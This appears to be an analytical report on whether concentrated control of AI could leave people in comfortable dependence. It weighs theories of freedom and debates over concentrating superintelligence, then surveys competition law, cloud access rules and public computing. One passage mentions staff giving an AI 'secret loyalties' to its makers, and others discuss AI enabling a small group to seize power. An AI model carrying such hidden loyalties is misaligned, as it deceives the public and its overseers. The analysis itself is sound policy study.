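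Elon Musk also spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, but Democrats won nearly all the statewide races there (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Several winners, including Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio, had campaigned on voters' unease about data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races.

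AI was only one issue. Voters were also angry about the cost of living and petrol prices, and Republicans would probably have lost many of these seats anyway. The AI industry's spending also succeeded in at least one primary. In June, Leading the Future spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

Part of the industry backed winning candidates. A network that received money from Anthropic helped elect Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who had written state AI laws in Colorado and California. An AI company therefore helped choose some of the people who will regulate it, though voters may like what these candidates promise.

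The result counts against the idea that controllers of AI can already buy the government they want. It is much weaker evidence against premise 3, because the voters of 2026 still did nearly all the work, paid most of the taxes and served in the army. No country has yet held an election when it didn't need its citizens for any of these things. But automation will probably take years to spread, and during that time people will have both votes and economic leverage. They could use them to secure a legal right to part of AI's output, which would be much harder to win after they had lost that leverage.

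## Whether comfortable dependence is a harm, and whether safety could justify it

Premise 5 of the soft prison argument is that living on controllers' terms is a form of confinement, however comfortable. People who agree about all the economics and politics could still disagree about this because they mean different things by freedom. Others accept that dependence takes something away but think the loss is justified, either because comfort matters more or because the world is safer when few people control powerful AI.

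### Three rooms

In the chapter "Of Power" in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), Locke describes a contented prisoner. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room with a person he longs to see, and locks the door. The man wakes, is glad of the company and wants to stay. Locke concludes that he stays voluntarily but isn't free, because he couldn't leave if he wanted to. So even if everyone in a soft prison were happy, their happiness wouldn't prove that they were free.

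A soft prison need not have a locked door, however. The door might be open, with a guard beside it who can lock it whenever he likes. Or there might be no guard, but the man can't walk and nobody will help him. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin would ask whether anyone is stopping the man, the philosopher Philip Pettit whether anyone could stop him at will, and the economist Amartya Sen whether he can actually leave.

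| Does the man lack freedom? | Berlin | Pettit | Sen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open door, with a guard who could lock it | No | Yes | Not for now |
| Open door, no guard, but he can't walk | No | No | Yes |

People in a soft prison would have no way to earn their own income, and those who control the AI infrastructure could cut off the income they receive at any time.

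### Berlin's liberal despot

Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, defines "negative" liberty as the area within which a person can act without obstruction by others. Skinner (2002), in *A Third Concept of Liberty*, stresses that the obstruction must prevent something the person could otherwise do. He recalls Thomas Hobbes's examples of a man in chains, who is not free to leave a room, and a man too ill to get out of bed, who is merely unable to leave.

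Berlin accepted that, by his definition of negative liberty, a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a great deal of it, perhaps more than some democracies do. He thought people might want to govern themselves as deeply as they want to be left alone, but he regarded these as different wishes. Controllers who provided for everyone and otherwise left them alone would therefore deprive them of self-government without taking much of their negative liberty.

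He would still object to some soft prisons, because he thinks it is wrong to leave a person only one option, however good the option and however kind the motive. Income that people could spend only on approved goods, or only if they lived in an approved way, would come close to that.

Berlin also thought that poverty counts as a loss of liberty only if other people's arrangements cause it. He would probably not call it coercion if people came to depend on controllers only because machines had outcompeted them, but he would have reason to if controllers had bought up the farmland or shut down rival suppliers to keep people dependent.

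### The kindly master

Pettit thinks Berlin's definition leaves out something important. He belongs to a "republican" tradition that goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. In Persuasion's *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, he describes the Roman example of a slave whose gentle, gullible master lets him do almost anything. The slave is still unfree because he acts only with his master's permission.

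The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of a slave who gets better at reading his master's moods, so his master interferes with him less and less. If freedom is the absence of interference, the slave becomes freer as he gets better at pleasing his master, which many people find hard to accept.

Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes Pettit's definition of domination, which says that one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices the other could make. Controllers in a soft prison could do this by definition, since people could neither leave nor hold them to account. So if Pettit is right, premise 5 is true even if the controllers never use their power.

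Today's AI companies only partly fit the definition. They can suspend customers or change a model's answers, but customers can usually go elsewhere, and companies have to obey the law. Hamilton thinks this accountability is already too weak, because the companies operate across borders and change their products faster than governments can regulate them. He gives the example of a man shopping for an engagement ring who browses privately so that targeted advertisements won't spoil the surprise. The man has changed his behaviour because of what the companies' software might do, even though nobody has stopped him doing anything.

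Qizilbash notes in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom* that Pettit also explains his view through Nora, the heroine of Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, who lives more comfortably than the slave. Her husband indulges her, but the law and customs of the time let him decide what she may do. She depends on his approval, much as people in a soft prison would depend on a controller's.

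### What people can actually do

Sen judges a society by people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. Income is only a means to these, and some people need more of it than others. A Mail & Guardian essay on his approach cites Wiebke Kuklys's research on British families with disabled members. These families often earn less, and they also get less out of each pound because they have extra needs. Kuklys found that this second disadvantage mattered four or five times as much as low income in explaining their deprivation.

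An equal payment to everyone would therefore leave some people much less able than others to live as they wished. By the same reasoning, a soft prison could give some people abilities they lack today. Someone who can't leave home without a carer might gain more from a reliable robot assistant than from any payment the government is likely to make.

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen compares three situations a disabled woman might be in. In the first, nobody helps her and she can't leave her house. In the second, volunteers always help her, so she can go out whenever she likes. In the third, she has well-paid servants who must do as she asks. Sen sees the great improvement between the first situation and the second. In Pettit's terms, the woman becomes free only in the third, when she no longer relies on anyone's goodwill. Sen thinks both differences matter and doesn't want a theory of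 freedom that ignores either.

His approach also depends on what it means for people's choices to determine what happens. Pettit (2001), in an article defending Sen, distinguishes a strong meaning, that people choose between the options themselves, from a weaker one, that they get what they would have chosen. An AI that knew someone well enough could meet the weaker condition without consulting them, by picking the home, job and friends they would have chosen. They would have everything they wanted but no practice in choosing, and no way to insist on their own choice if the AI began to guess wrong.

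### Equal incomes, by right and by gift

Imagine two societies in which AI does nearly all the work and every adult receives $60,000 a year. In one, the constitution guarantees the income, and a court can seize a controller's assets if the payments stop. In the other, the payments are a gift from the controllers. The controllers have never missed a payment, but they could stop tomorrow and nobody could do anything about it. For 30 years, people in the two societies buy the same things and live equally long.

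Berlin would find little difference in negative liberty between the two groups, provided the controllers didn't interfere in people's lives. Pettit would call only the people with the guaranteed income free. His test of whether people have enough protection is whether they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sen would ask what each group could do besides buy things. If people living on the gift were afraid to criticise the controllers, or didn't dare have children because the money might stop, they would lack abilities that people with the guaranteed income had, even if both groups had the same amount of money.

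Several philosophers have developed an objection, suggested by William Paley in the eighteenth century, that what Pettit calls freedom may be only security against interference. On this view, the gift is worse than the guarantee only because it is more likely to stop. If the controllers have a 2 per cent chance of stopping the gift in any year, the chance that they do so within 30 years is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45 per cent. If a parliament were just as likely to repeal the guarantee, the objection implies that the two groups would be equally free because they would be equally secure.

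Pettit replies that relying on a master's good character is different from limiting his power, even if both make interference unlikely. The two societies support his distinction in one respect. People with a guaranteed income can act to reduce the 2 per cent risk by voting against repeal, suing, or publishing evidence that a controller is preparing to default. People living on a gift can reduce it only by keeping the controllers happy, the behaviour that makes the clever slave seem unfree. But Paley's objection is a good reason not to treat a right on paper as secure when a government could quickly repeal it.

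### Comfort as compensation

Some people would accept all this and still choose the gift, because they care more about people's well-being than their freedom. Berlin agreed that a starving or sick person needs food or medicine before political rights, and that people may reasonably give up freedom for other goods. He only insisted that they admit the loss and not call the result a different kind of freedom.

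For someone with nothing, a revocable gift is plainly better than no gift. The choice is harder when the alternative is a smaller but secure income. Suppose people could have either $50,000 a year by right or $100,000 as a gift, and that the gift, once withdrawn, never returned. If p is the chance of withdrawal each year after the first payment, the gift's average total over 30 years is

$100,000 × [1 − (1 − p)³⁰]/p

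The guaranteed income totals $1.5 million over the 30 years. The gift is worth more on average if p is below about 5.4 per cent. But at 5.4 per cent, the gift has about a four in five chance of stopping before the 30 years are up, leaving people with no income. Everyone might also lose it on the same day, in which case friends and relatives couldn't help. A person who cares only about welfare therefore has good reason to prefer the smaller guaranteed income unless the controllers are extremely reliable.

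A related defence of the soft prison is that everyone is already dependent. Few people in a modern city could grow their own food, repair the power grid or treat their own appendicitis. But Pettit doesn't object to dependence as such. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of Andrea, who hands Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only at a day's notice, however much she begs. Bob can stop her from drinking, but only on her instructions, so he does not dominate her. An electricity company that must serve every customer at a regulated price is in a similar position, because it can't cut off customers for their opinions.

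No society has removed every unchecked power, and Paley complained that definitions of liberty like Pettit's raise hopes that nobody can satisfy. Pettit can answer that domination comes in degrees. A tenant with one month's notice is less secure than a tenant with a year's, and both are better off than Pullman's workers, whose employer owned their homes. The fact that people are already somewhat dependent is therefore a poor reason to accept much more dependence.

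### The case for secure power

Another defence of concentrated control is that it could be safer than the alternative. Seth Herd made this case in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong. He suggests that if superintelligence reliably obeys whoever controls it, the least bad outcome may be for one person or a small group to have that control.

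Herd argues that past rulers treated people badly because they feared rivals who might kill them, wanted their subjects' labour and land, and had advisers who lied to them. Under Khrushchev, for example, a Soviet official promised to triple his region's meat production and managed it only by slaughtering animals that the region needed for later years. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and no need to exploit anyone, and could get honest advice by asking for it. Making everyone rich would cost almost nothing. Since most people wish others more good than ill, Herd expects such a ruler to be generous and to become a better person over decades or centuries of safety.

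He estimates a 90 to 99 per cent chance of good or very good outcomes if one person gained this power and kept it, and a 1 to 10 per cent chance of very bad ones, such as permanent rule by a sadist. He says the psychological evidence is indirect and that he is very uncertain, because nobody has ever held this kind of power. The percentages are therefore guesses. Even if they are correct, a chance as high as 10 per cent of a cruel ruler whom nobody could ever remove is an enormous risk.

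### What past rulers suggest

Herd developed his case in a debate with another LessWrong user, cousin_it, published as *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* cousin_it points to King Leopold II, who treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly during the same years. The Belgians had much more power to resist him, so his character alone can't explain the difference. Herd argues that Leopold mistreated the Congolese because he wanted their rubber, whereas a ruler with superintelligence wouldn't need anything from people. cousin_it answers that such a ruler may not want people around either, and might prefer to create new beings more to his taste.

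cousin_it also doubts that rulers would tolerate honest advice, since they have usually preferred advisers who agree with them and could demand the same from an AI. A commenter on the debate imagines giving the power to a three-year-old who never faces a difficulty unless he asks for one. The child would be perfectly safe, but he probably wouldn't grow up wise. People often improve because something has gone wrong or someone has stood up to them, and secure power would remove both kinds of pressure.

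Another of cousin_it's examples is India, which had repeated famines under British rule and none on that scale after independence. Sen has argued that no famine has ever taken hold in a functioning democracy with a free press. Newspapers report the hunger early, and politicians who ignore it lose elections. This partly supports Herd, since better information would have prevented many deaths. But a free press and elections also give rulers a reason to act on what they know. Herd's ruler would have all the information but would still have to want to use it.

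Neither side can prove its case from history, because past rulers always needed other people. The disagreement also does not affect premise 5. If everything went as Herd hopes, people would be richer than today's billionaires but would depend for all of it on one person they could not replace. They would still be in a soft prison, even if that person were unusually kind. Herd recognises part of the problem, and thinks it would be much better if a small group controlled the AI under the public's direction.

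### Many owners of dangerous AI

Herd is on firmer ground when he warns against giving everyone AI that can invent weapons. Suppose N people have such an AI, each has a probability p of attempting a catastrophic attack, and defenders stop a fraction d of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − [1 − p(1 − d)]^N

If 1,000 people each have a 0.1 per cent chance of trying and there are no defences, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. To reduce that to 5 per cent, roughly the middle of Herd's range for a single ruler, defenders would have to stop about 95 per cent of attempts. With a million people, they would have to stop 99.995 per cent.

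cousin_it thinks defenders could do it. They would have powerful AI too, so someone could quickly develop a cure for a home-made virus, and the police could shoot down an attacker's drones. Herd replies that this would have to work against every weapon anyone might invent. He also thinks it would require surveillance so thorough that whoever ran it would hold the concentrated power that wide distribution was supposed to prevent.

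He limits this argument to future AI that could threaten humanity's survival. He thinks spreading today's open-weight models probably makes the world safer. He would prefer that nobody build superintelligence until people understand it better.

### Barak's reply

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, rejects benevolent rulers of any kind. His July 2026 essay *All Watched Over* discusses a possibility Dario Amodei raised, with many caveats, in which AI systems distribute resources to people based on what the systems judge worth rewarding. Barak compares this to parents looking after children and deciding when to reward them, and thinks it looks much like a benevolent dictatorship.

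Barak accepts that AI is dangerous but points out that governments have often used real threats to justify taking away too much freedom. There were Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy era, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its mass surveillance. He thinks in hindsight that the loss of liberty was not worth it in either case. He wants developers to test both the risks and the safeguards instead of pursuing perfect safety, and he wants no company, government or AI to have a "monopoly on intelligence". In his view, the United States has done well for 250 years because its institutions limit presidents, few of whom were especially virtuous.

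These precedents only partly support Barak's argument. A society could survive missing a few spies or terrorists because none of them could have killed most of humanity from a basement. Barak doesn't explain how it could survive missing a few people with AI-designed plagues. His argument is much stronger against rule by a single person. Herd needs that person to be good and to stay good for centuries, whereas a system of checks can survive a bad president. Barak also doubts that a few people could take control now and share it later, since revolutions that promise this often end in dictatorship.

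### A single Western project

Some people have proposed a less extreme form of concentration, in which the US government would merge the leading American AGI projects or shut down all but one. The research organisation Forethought weighed this idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). With one project, Western companies would no longer neglect safety to race each other, and there would be fewer systems for thieves to break into. But China might speed up in response, and spies would have a more tempting target.

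A single project would certainly make power more concentrated. No rival company would have the expertise and the motive to expose its wrongdoing, and it would face less pressure to sell its best AI widely and cheaply. It would also be closely tied to the government. Its staff could more easily give its AI secret loyalties, meaning hidden tendencies to favour its makers. Forethought concluded that a single project would probably do more harm than good, but stressed that it was very unsure.

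In the comments on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a critic compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some disastrous balls. If each project has a 10 per cent chance of disaster, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of five independent projects ends in disaster. A co-author replied that a single success might save everyone, because a project that solved the main safety problem could show the rest how. If each project has a 40 per cent chance of solving it, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one of the five does.

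Both calculations are correct, so the disagreement is about whether one failure or one success would decide the outcome. The note predicts that the successes will matter more for the next few years, but says this could reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world. That seems reasonable, and it makes a permanent merger hard to justify by today's risks.

A single project could also have narrow powers. Forethought suggests limiting it to training the basic model and testing its safety, after which it would have to share the model with companies that would adapt it and compete to sell it. This would separate control of the most dangerous step from control of sales. However, officials could abandon the arrangement. A company that stops serving its customers loses them to competitors, but a single project might ignore the rules once it was powerful enough. A project run by several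 governments would face the same problem on a larger scale. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to succeed would become the world's government in practice.

### Dangerous abilities and ordinary benefits

People who argue from safety often start with the claim that only a few people should be able to use dangerous abilities and conclude that only a few should control what AI produces. The conclusion doesn't follow. Governments decide who may handle enriched uranium, for example, but anyone can buy electricity from a nuclear power station.

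The same could be true of an AI that can design both vaccines and viruses. A government could allow only licensed laboratories to use its full biological abilities, require them to sell the vaccines cheaply, and tax their profits. Patients would get the benefit without being able to make a virus. Herd's warning about weapons may justify the licence, but it is no reason to let the laboratories' owners keep the profits or choose which countries get the vaccines.

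Most people already use AI on roughly these terms. Developers sell models widely and block some requests, though they mostly choose the restrictions themselves. A commenter on Herd's debate thinks this works fairly well, but wants the public to have more say over the restrictions before superintelligence arrives. The commenter also wants to make it much harder for a company, a hacker or a head of state to seize the system.

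The dangers and benefits of AI become harder to separate as the restricted abilities become more powerful. A licensed laboratory has to obey a court order because the police can enforce it. But if a small group held AI that could defeat the police and the army, everyone else would get vaccines and income only if that group chose to provide them.

Concentration doesn't automatically lead to permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone predicting that outcome must also explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Safety can justify keeping some abilities from most people, as it did for a few months with Claude Mythos Preview. But defenders of a soft prison would also have to show that courts, legislatures and inspectors could not oversee the people who kept those abilities.

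## Competition law, access rules and public computing

When a company controls something everyone needs, courts and legislatures can already stop it from buying its rivals, bar it from competing with its own customers, or make it serve everyone on equal terms. Governments can also build computers of their own. These measures target premises 1 and 2 of the soft prison argument by giving people another supplier or a right to be served, but they don't directly address premise 3, the loss of bargaining power if AI replaces human work.

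### Mergers and lawsuits

Merger control counters premise 1 by stopping controllers from buying potential competitors. A company planning a large acquisition usually has to notify regulators, who can challenge the deal before it closes. In December 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, a British company that licenses chip designs to many of Nvidia's rivals. British and EU regulators were also investigating the deal, and Nvidia abandoned it two months later.

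A company can gain influence over a rival without buying it. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and paid to license its models. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treated this as a merger but allowed it. In 2025 the CMA concluded that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. Staff at the FTC (2025) studied the stakes that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft had taken in AI developers. In a non-binding report, they warned that such deals could make it harder for the developers to switch cloud providers.

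Antitrust lawsuits deal with companies that already have too much power and have abused it. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge ruled against Google in August 2024. A year later, the judge ordered Google to share some search data with competitors and banned exclusive deals for its search engine and Gemini chatbot. Google appealed. The remedy came almost five years after the lawsuit began, and OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in the meantime.

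### The case for rules made in advance

The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that American antitrust law alone is too narrow and too slow to deal with AI. They give several examples of antitrust claims that would probably fail.

If a cloud company sells compute below cost to drive a smaller host out of business, the host would have to show, under a 1993 Supreme Court ruling, that the cloud company was likely to recover its losses later. A cloud company could also charge an independent AI developer so much for compute that the developer can't match the price of the cloud company's own model. Internet companies made a similar complaint about AT&T, which charged them high prices to use its lines while selling its own internet service cheaply. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint in 2009 because AT&T had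 no duty to sell them access and therefore didn't have to offer terms that let them compete.

A third kind of claim relies on the "essential facilities" doctrine, under which a monopolist must share something its competitors can't do without. A 1983 appeals court ruling set four conditions: a monopolist controls the facility, a competitor can't reasonably duplicate it, the monopolist has refused access, and providing access is feasible. Narechania and Sitaraman think parts of AI infrastructure might qualify, but the Supreme Court has never adopted the doctrine. An AI developer would also struggle to prove the monopoly condition, since one turned away by Amazon can ask Microsoft.

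Lawsuits also deal with one company at a time, and the businesses with the best evidence may be afraid to sue. An AI developer that rents its computers from Amazon has good reason not to sue it. By the time a judge rules, customers may have built their systems around the dominant company's products. A rule made in advance can cover many companies from the start, and an expert agency can revise it more easily than a court can revise a precedent.

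Narechania and Sitaraman reject the usual objection that AI changes too quickly for such rules, because the structure of the industry changes much more slowly than the technology. That is true of chip fabrication, where the largest companies have kept their ranking for years, but less true of models. They also cite the "Collingridge dilemma", named after the author of a 1980 book on controlling technology. The dilemma is that regulators know too little early on to act well, and later the industry is too powerful for them to act at all.

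### Separating clouds from AI developers

Structural separation bars the owner of infrastructure from competing with the businesses that depend on it. This targets premise 2, because an owner with no product of its own has less reason to give those businesses bad terms. Congress tried it on American railways in the Hepburn Act of 1906, when some railways owned coal mines and could favour their own coal over that of other mines. With one exception, the Act banned railways from carrying goods they had an interest in. But in 1909 the Supreme Court ruled that a railway could still carry coal from a company in which it only owned shares, so railways could avoid the ban by holding their mines through separate companies.

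Narechania and Sitaraman suggest separating cloud computing from AI models and applications. Clouds would sell computing to everyone, much as power companies sell electricity. Google would have to choose between its cloud business and Gemini, or split them into separate companies. This would be fairly easy to enforce, since regulators would only need to check which businesses a company owned, not whether it treated thousands of customers fairly. Narechania and Sitaraman would let companies both design chips and run clouds for now, because combining the two may improve both.

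Separation can also raise prices if it leaves two monopolists that each add a markup. In the earlier subscription example, this raised the price from $60 to $80. Separation is therefore more likely to help users if at least one of the two stages is competitive.

If the rule let cloud companies own shares in AI developers, it would have the same weakness as the Hepburn Act, but banning such investments would cut off money that helped Anthropic and OpenAI challenge Google. Limiting the size of each stake and banning exclusive contracts might be a reasonable compromise, though regulators would have more to monitor.

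### A duty to serve everyone

Common carriers, such as railways and telephone companies, must accept any customer who pays and follows the rules. Non-discrimination duties also require similar treatment and prices for customers. Narechania and Sitaraman would consider such duties for clouds, for models, and for chipmakers while chips are scarce. A strict version would have stopped Anthropic from cutting Windsurf's access to Claude because a competitor might buy Windsurf.

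To enforce a duty like this, outsiders need to know what the company is doing. *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (Goodman, 2026) suggests requiring companies to disclose how much compute they control, who gets it (including themselves) and on what terms. Otherwise, a small developer can't tell whether a cloud provider has run out of processors or is saving them for its own models.

Equal treatment is little help if everyone faces the same excessive price, so regulators sometimes set the price as well. They usually let a utility collect

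allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + r × B

where B is the value of its remaining investment and r is a fair rate of return. Suppose the monopolist in the subscription example needs $700 a month, on top of $20 per subscriber, to pay for equipment and training with a fair return. The lowest price that covers this is $30, since 70 people would subscribe and each would contribute $10. Users would gain $2,450, compared with $800 at the monopoly price of $60.

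However, a price cap doesn't increase the number of processors. If the company had equipment for only 40 subscribers, someone would have to choose among the 70 people who wanted the service at $30, perhaps by a queue or a lottery. The regulator would also have to estimate how quickly the equipment was losing value, which is much harder for AI processors than for water pipes.

Any duty to serve needs exceptions, since developers should be able to refuse customers who want help with cyberattacks. But companies could use a security exception to shut out competitors. When Anthropic banned Chinese-controlled firms, it gave both national security and the risk of copying as reasons, and a regulator might struggle to tell which mattered more. A duty to serve also can't protect customers from a government that orders the company to stop providing service, as the US government did with Fable 5.

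Governments can repeal these duties too. The US communications regulator imposed equal-treatment rules on internet providers in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024. A federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025.

### Investment and incumbents

Critics of access rules argue that companies will build less if they have to share what they build. The US Supreme Court warned in 2004 that forced sharing could give the owner, its rival or both less incentive to invest. Amazon made a similar argument in 2026 about EU plans to regulate its cloud, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act*.

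Narechania and Sitaraman reply that unregulated owners also discourage investment. They cite economists who have modelled "kill zones", markets that venture capitalists avoid because a dominant platform would probably drive out any new company. They also say that online businesses flourished partly because rules kept internet providers from favouring their own services.

Less money could go into data centres while more goes into the businesses that use them. While compute is this scarce, a fall in construction would hurt users badly. This is a good reason for caution about price caps, which directly reduce the return on a new data centre. Rules that make it easier for customers to leave carry less risk, because a company that serves its customers well should keep most of them.

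Critics also warn that regulation can protect the companies it is meant to restrain. A large cloud company can afford a compliance department, but a new one may not be able to. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that rules can create barriers to entry. In 1935, for example, after lorries had begun taking business from the railways, Congress put road haulage under the railway regulator. New hauliers then needed permits, and railways could object to their applications. Congress did not remove most of these restrictions until 1980.

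Legislators can reduce this danger by applying rules only to the largest companies, though they then have to decide which companies to include. Microsoft complains that EU regulators are ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud.

### Moving between clouds

A customer has portability if it can take its data and software to another supplier, and interoperability if it can use different suppliers' systems together. Changing phone companies once meant telling everyone a new number, which discouraged customers from switching until regulators required companies to let them keep their old one. For AI, Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common interface, so that an application written for OpenAI's model could send the same requests to Google's. This would weaken premise 2 by giving customers a better alternative to their current supplier.

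The cost of moving limits how much a supplier can overcharge. Suppose it would cost the Lisbon hospital €120,000 to change cloud providers and the hospital plans three years ahead. Its current provider can charge up to €40,000 a year more than a rival before moving becomes worthwhile. If €12,000 of that cost is a fee for transferring data, abolishing the fee reduces the possible overcharge by only €4,000 a year. Most of the cost comes from rewriting software, retraining staff and rebuilding the system that controls who may open which records.

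The EU has gone furthest in regulating cloud computing. From January 2027, its Data Act bans fees for switching cloud providers. Its Digital Markets Act places wider duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses rely on to reach their customers. Gatekeepers must limit how far they favour their own products, let customers take their data elsewhere and make their services work with others.

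In June 2026 the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft its preliminary view that their cloud services should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, even though neither meets the Act's numerical thresholds. The Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites high switching costs and notes that AI tools and partnerships have become a decisive factor in how businesses choose a cloud provider. On 30 November, sources told Reuters that the final decision was due within weeks and would add new conditions, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. The companies would then have six months to comply. A separate investigation is examining whether the Act's existing duties suit cloud computing.

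Britain has relied more on persuasion. In July 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA's) *Cloud services market investigation* recommended that the regulator consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it impose binding rules on them. The CMA had provisionally estimated that better competition could save customers more than £400 million a year, according to the law firm Travers Smith. In March 2026, its board accepted voluntary changes instead. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, lists the government's instruction to focus on economic growth among the reasons.

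The CMA reported that by October the two companies had dropped transfer fees for customers who were leaving and had begun connecting their data centres with Google's. It still wanted them to make it easier to manage staff logins and permissions across several clouds. Kip Meek, who had chaired the investigation, told The Stack that the voluntary approach was "perfectly sensible and pragmatic". The approach has probably brought some benefits sooner than a formal process would have. But the commitments aren't binding, as Tech Policy Press points out, so customers depend on the CMA's willingness to open a formal investigation if progress stops.

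The CMA is taking a firmer approach to Microsoft's business software, which has about 20 million monthly users in Britain. It proposes to give Microsoft strategic market status in business software and must decide by 13 February 2027. That status would let the CMA act if Microsoft made it hard for rival AI tools to compete with its assistant, Copilot. Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026) explains that the CMA could also tackle the licence terms Microsoft sets for running its software on rival clouds. Microsoft says its products already work with competing services, according to The Indian Express's *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*. In June the CMA also required Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features.

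The United States has no equivalent of these British and European laws, so its regulators depend mainly on merger reviews and lawsuits. This matters to people elsewhere because the largest cloud providers and most leading AI developers are American.

### Support for open-weight models

Open-weight models weaken premise 1 as it applies to models. Governments can support such models by paying for their training, lending computers or choosing them for public services. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model they had trained on a public supercomputer. They published its training data and methods as well as its parameters. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, one-fortieth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

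Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open models can do much for competition on their own. Some licences stop users from competing with the model's maker. Large companies can also profit from work that others have given away. In 2019 Amazon launched a paid database service modelled on the open-source product MongoDB and began competing with the company behind it. A dominant company may also release software for free to strengthen its position, as Google did with Android, which attracted app makers to Android phones.

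In 2024 Narechania and Sitaraman suggested that open models might quickly fall behind closed ones. So far the best open models have stayed within months of the best closed ones, so they have been a stronger check on AI developers than Narechania and Sitaraman expected. Their other objection, that open models still depend on the cloud, has held up better, since most users still need it to run the strongest ones.

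### Public computing programmes

A "public option" is a service that a government provides alongside private ones, such as a public library or a municipal swimming pool. Several governments have built or planned public computing for AI:

| Programme | Capacity | Money | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | A pilot that shares time on government machines and credits from companies | $2.6 billion over six years, proposed in 2023 | Researchers and students; more than 600 projects by late 2025 |
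| UK AI Research Resource | About 5,400 Nvidia processors in Bristol and 1,000 Intel ones in Cambridge | £225 million for the Bristol machine; £1 billion promised for expansion | Researchers and smaller companies |
| EU AI gigafactories | Up to five sites, with about 100,000 advanced processors planned for each | €20 billion target, public and private | Companies and researchers |
| California's CalCompute | Still at the design stage, with a plan due by January 2027 | None set aside in the 2025 law | Mainly researchers, under current plans |

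These programmes are small compared with the computing resources and spending of the leading companies. When Britain opened Isambard-AI in Bristol in July 2025, Elon Musk's xAI already had about 200,000 Nvidia processors at its Memphis site, about 37 times as many as Isambard-AI. The British government plans to expand its research computing twentyfold by 2030. That would be equivalent to about 109,000 processors of the kind used in Isambard-AI, just over half the number xAI had in Memphis in 2025. The proposed six-year budget for NAIRR would have covered Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs for about 24 days in the third quarter of 2026.

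A public option this small can't do much to lower prices. In the subscription example, if a public service supplies k of the 80 people who value AI at more than it costs to provide, the monopolist's most profitable price for the rest is 60 − k/2 dollars. A service for two people lowers the price from $60 to $59. To lower it to $40, the government would have to serve 40 people, half the potential market.

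However, most of these programmes are meant to serve researchers who could not pay commercial prices. For example, a university team with its own allocation on Isambard-AI can test an open-weight model without relying on an AI company's free credits. Testing closed models would still require the developer's permission.

Public computing brings less benefit if the government rents the capacity from large cloud companies. Narechania and Sitaraman warned that the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) might do this and strengthen the companies it was meant to provide an alternative to. Its pilot relies partly on such companies. Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits, and Nvidia pledged $30 million worth of technology and support.

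Goodman proposes making the largest data centre builders set aside "civic compute credits" for nonprofits, local governments and schools, much as American cable companies had to reserve channels for public use. The supply of credits would grow as companies built more, and the scheme would need little public money. But the companies would still run the machines, so the credits would need legal protection against interference by them.

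### Whether governments become the new controllers

Public computing adds a supplier, but it also gives control to the government that pays for it, which can close the programme, choose who may use it and refuse research it dislikes. In August 2024 a new British government cancelled plans for an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh to save money, and ten months later it promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer there. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation, which leads NAIRR, cancelled more than a thousand research grants. Many funded work on diversity or misinformation, and the agency said they no longer matched its priorities. A government could withdraw computing time for the same reasons.

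Public ownership also does not reduce dependence further up the supply chain. Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia processors that TSMC made, and the EU's gigafactories will probably rely on similar chips. A European government that owned every machine in a public data centre could still be unable to replace them if the United States restricted exports. Private investors are also due to provide much of the money for the gigafactories, and may expect a say in who uses them.

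How far public computing disperses control depends on who allocates it. Ministers gain power if they can choose each user, but much less if an independent panel allocates access under published rules and hears appeals. Goodman imagines a network of computers run by different US states, which would let a researcher refused in one state apply in another. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that neither companies nor governments should control AI without the people it affects. They favour local AI councils, public audits and shared control of data, but admit that people who are consulted often have no real power.

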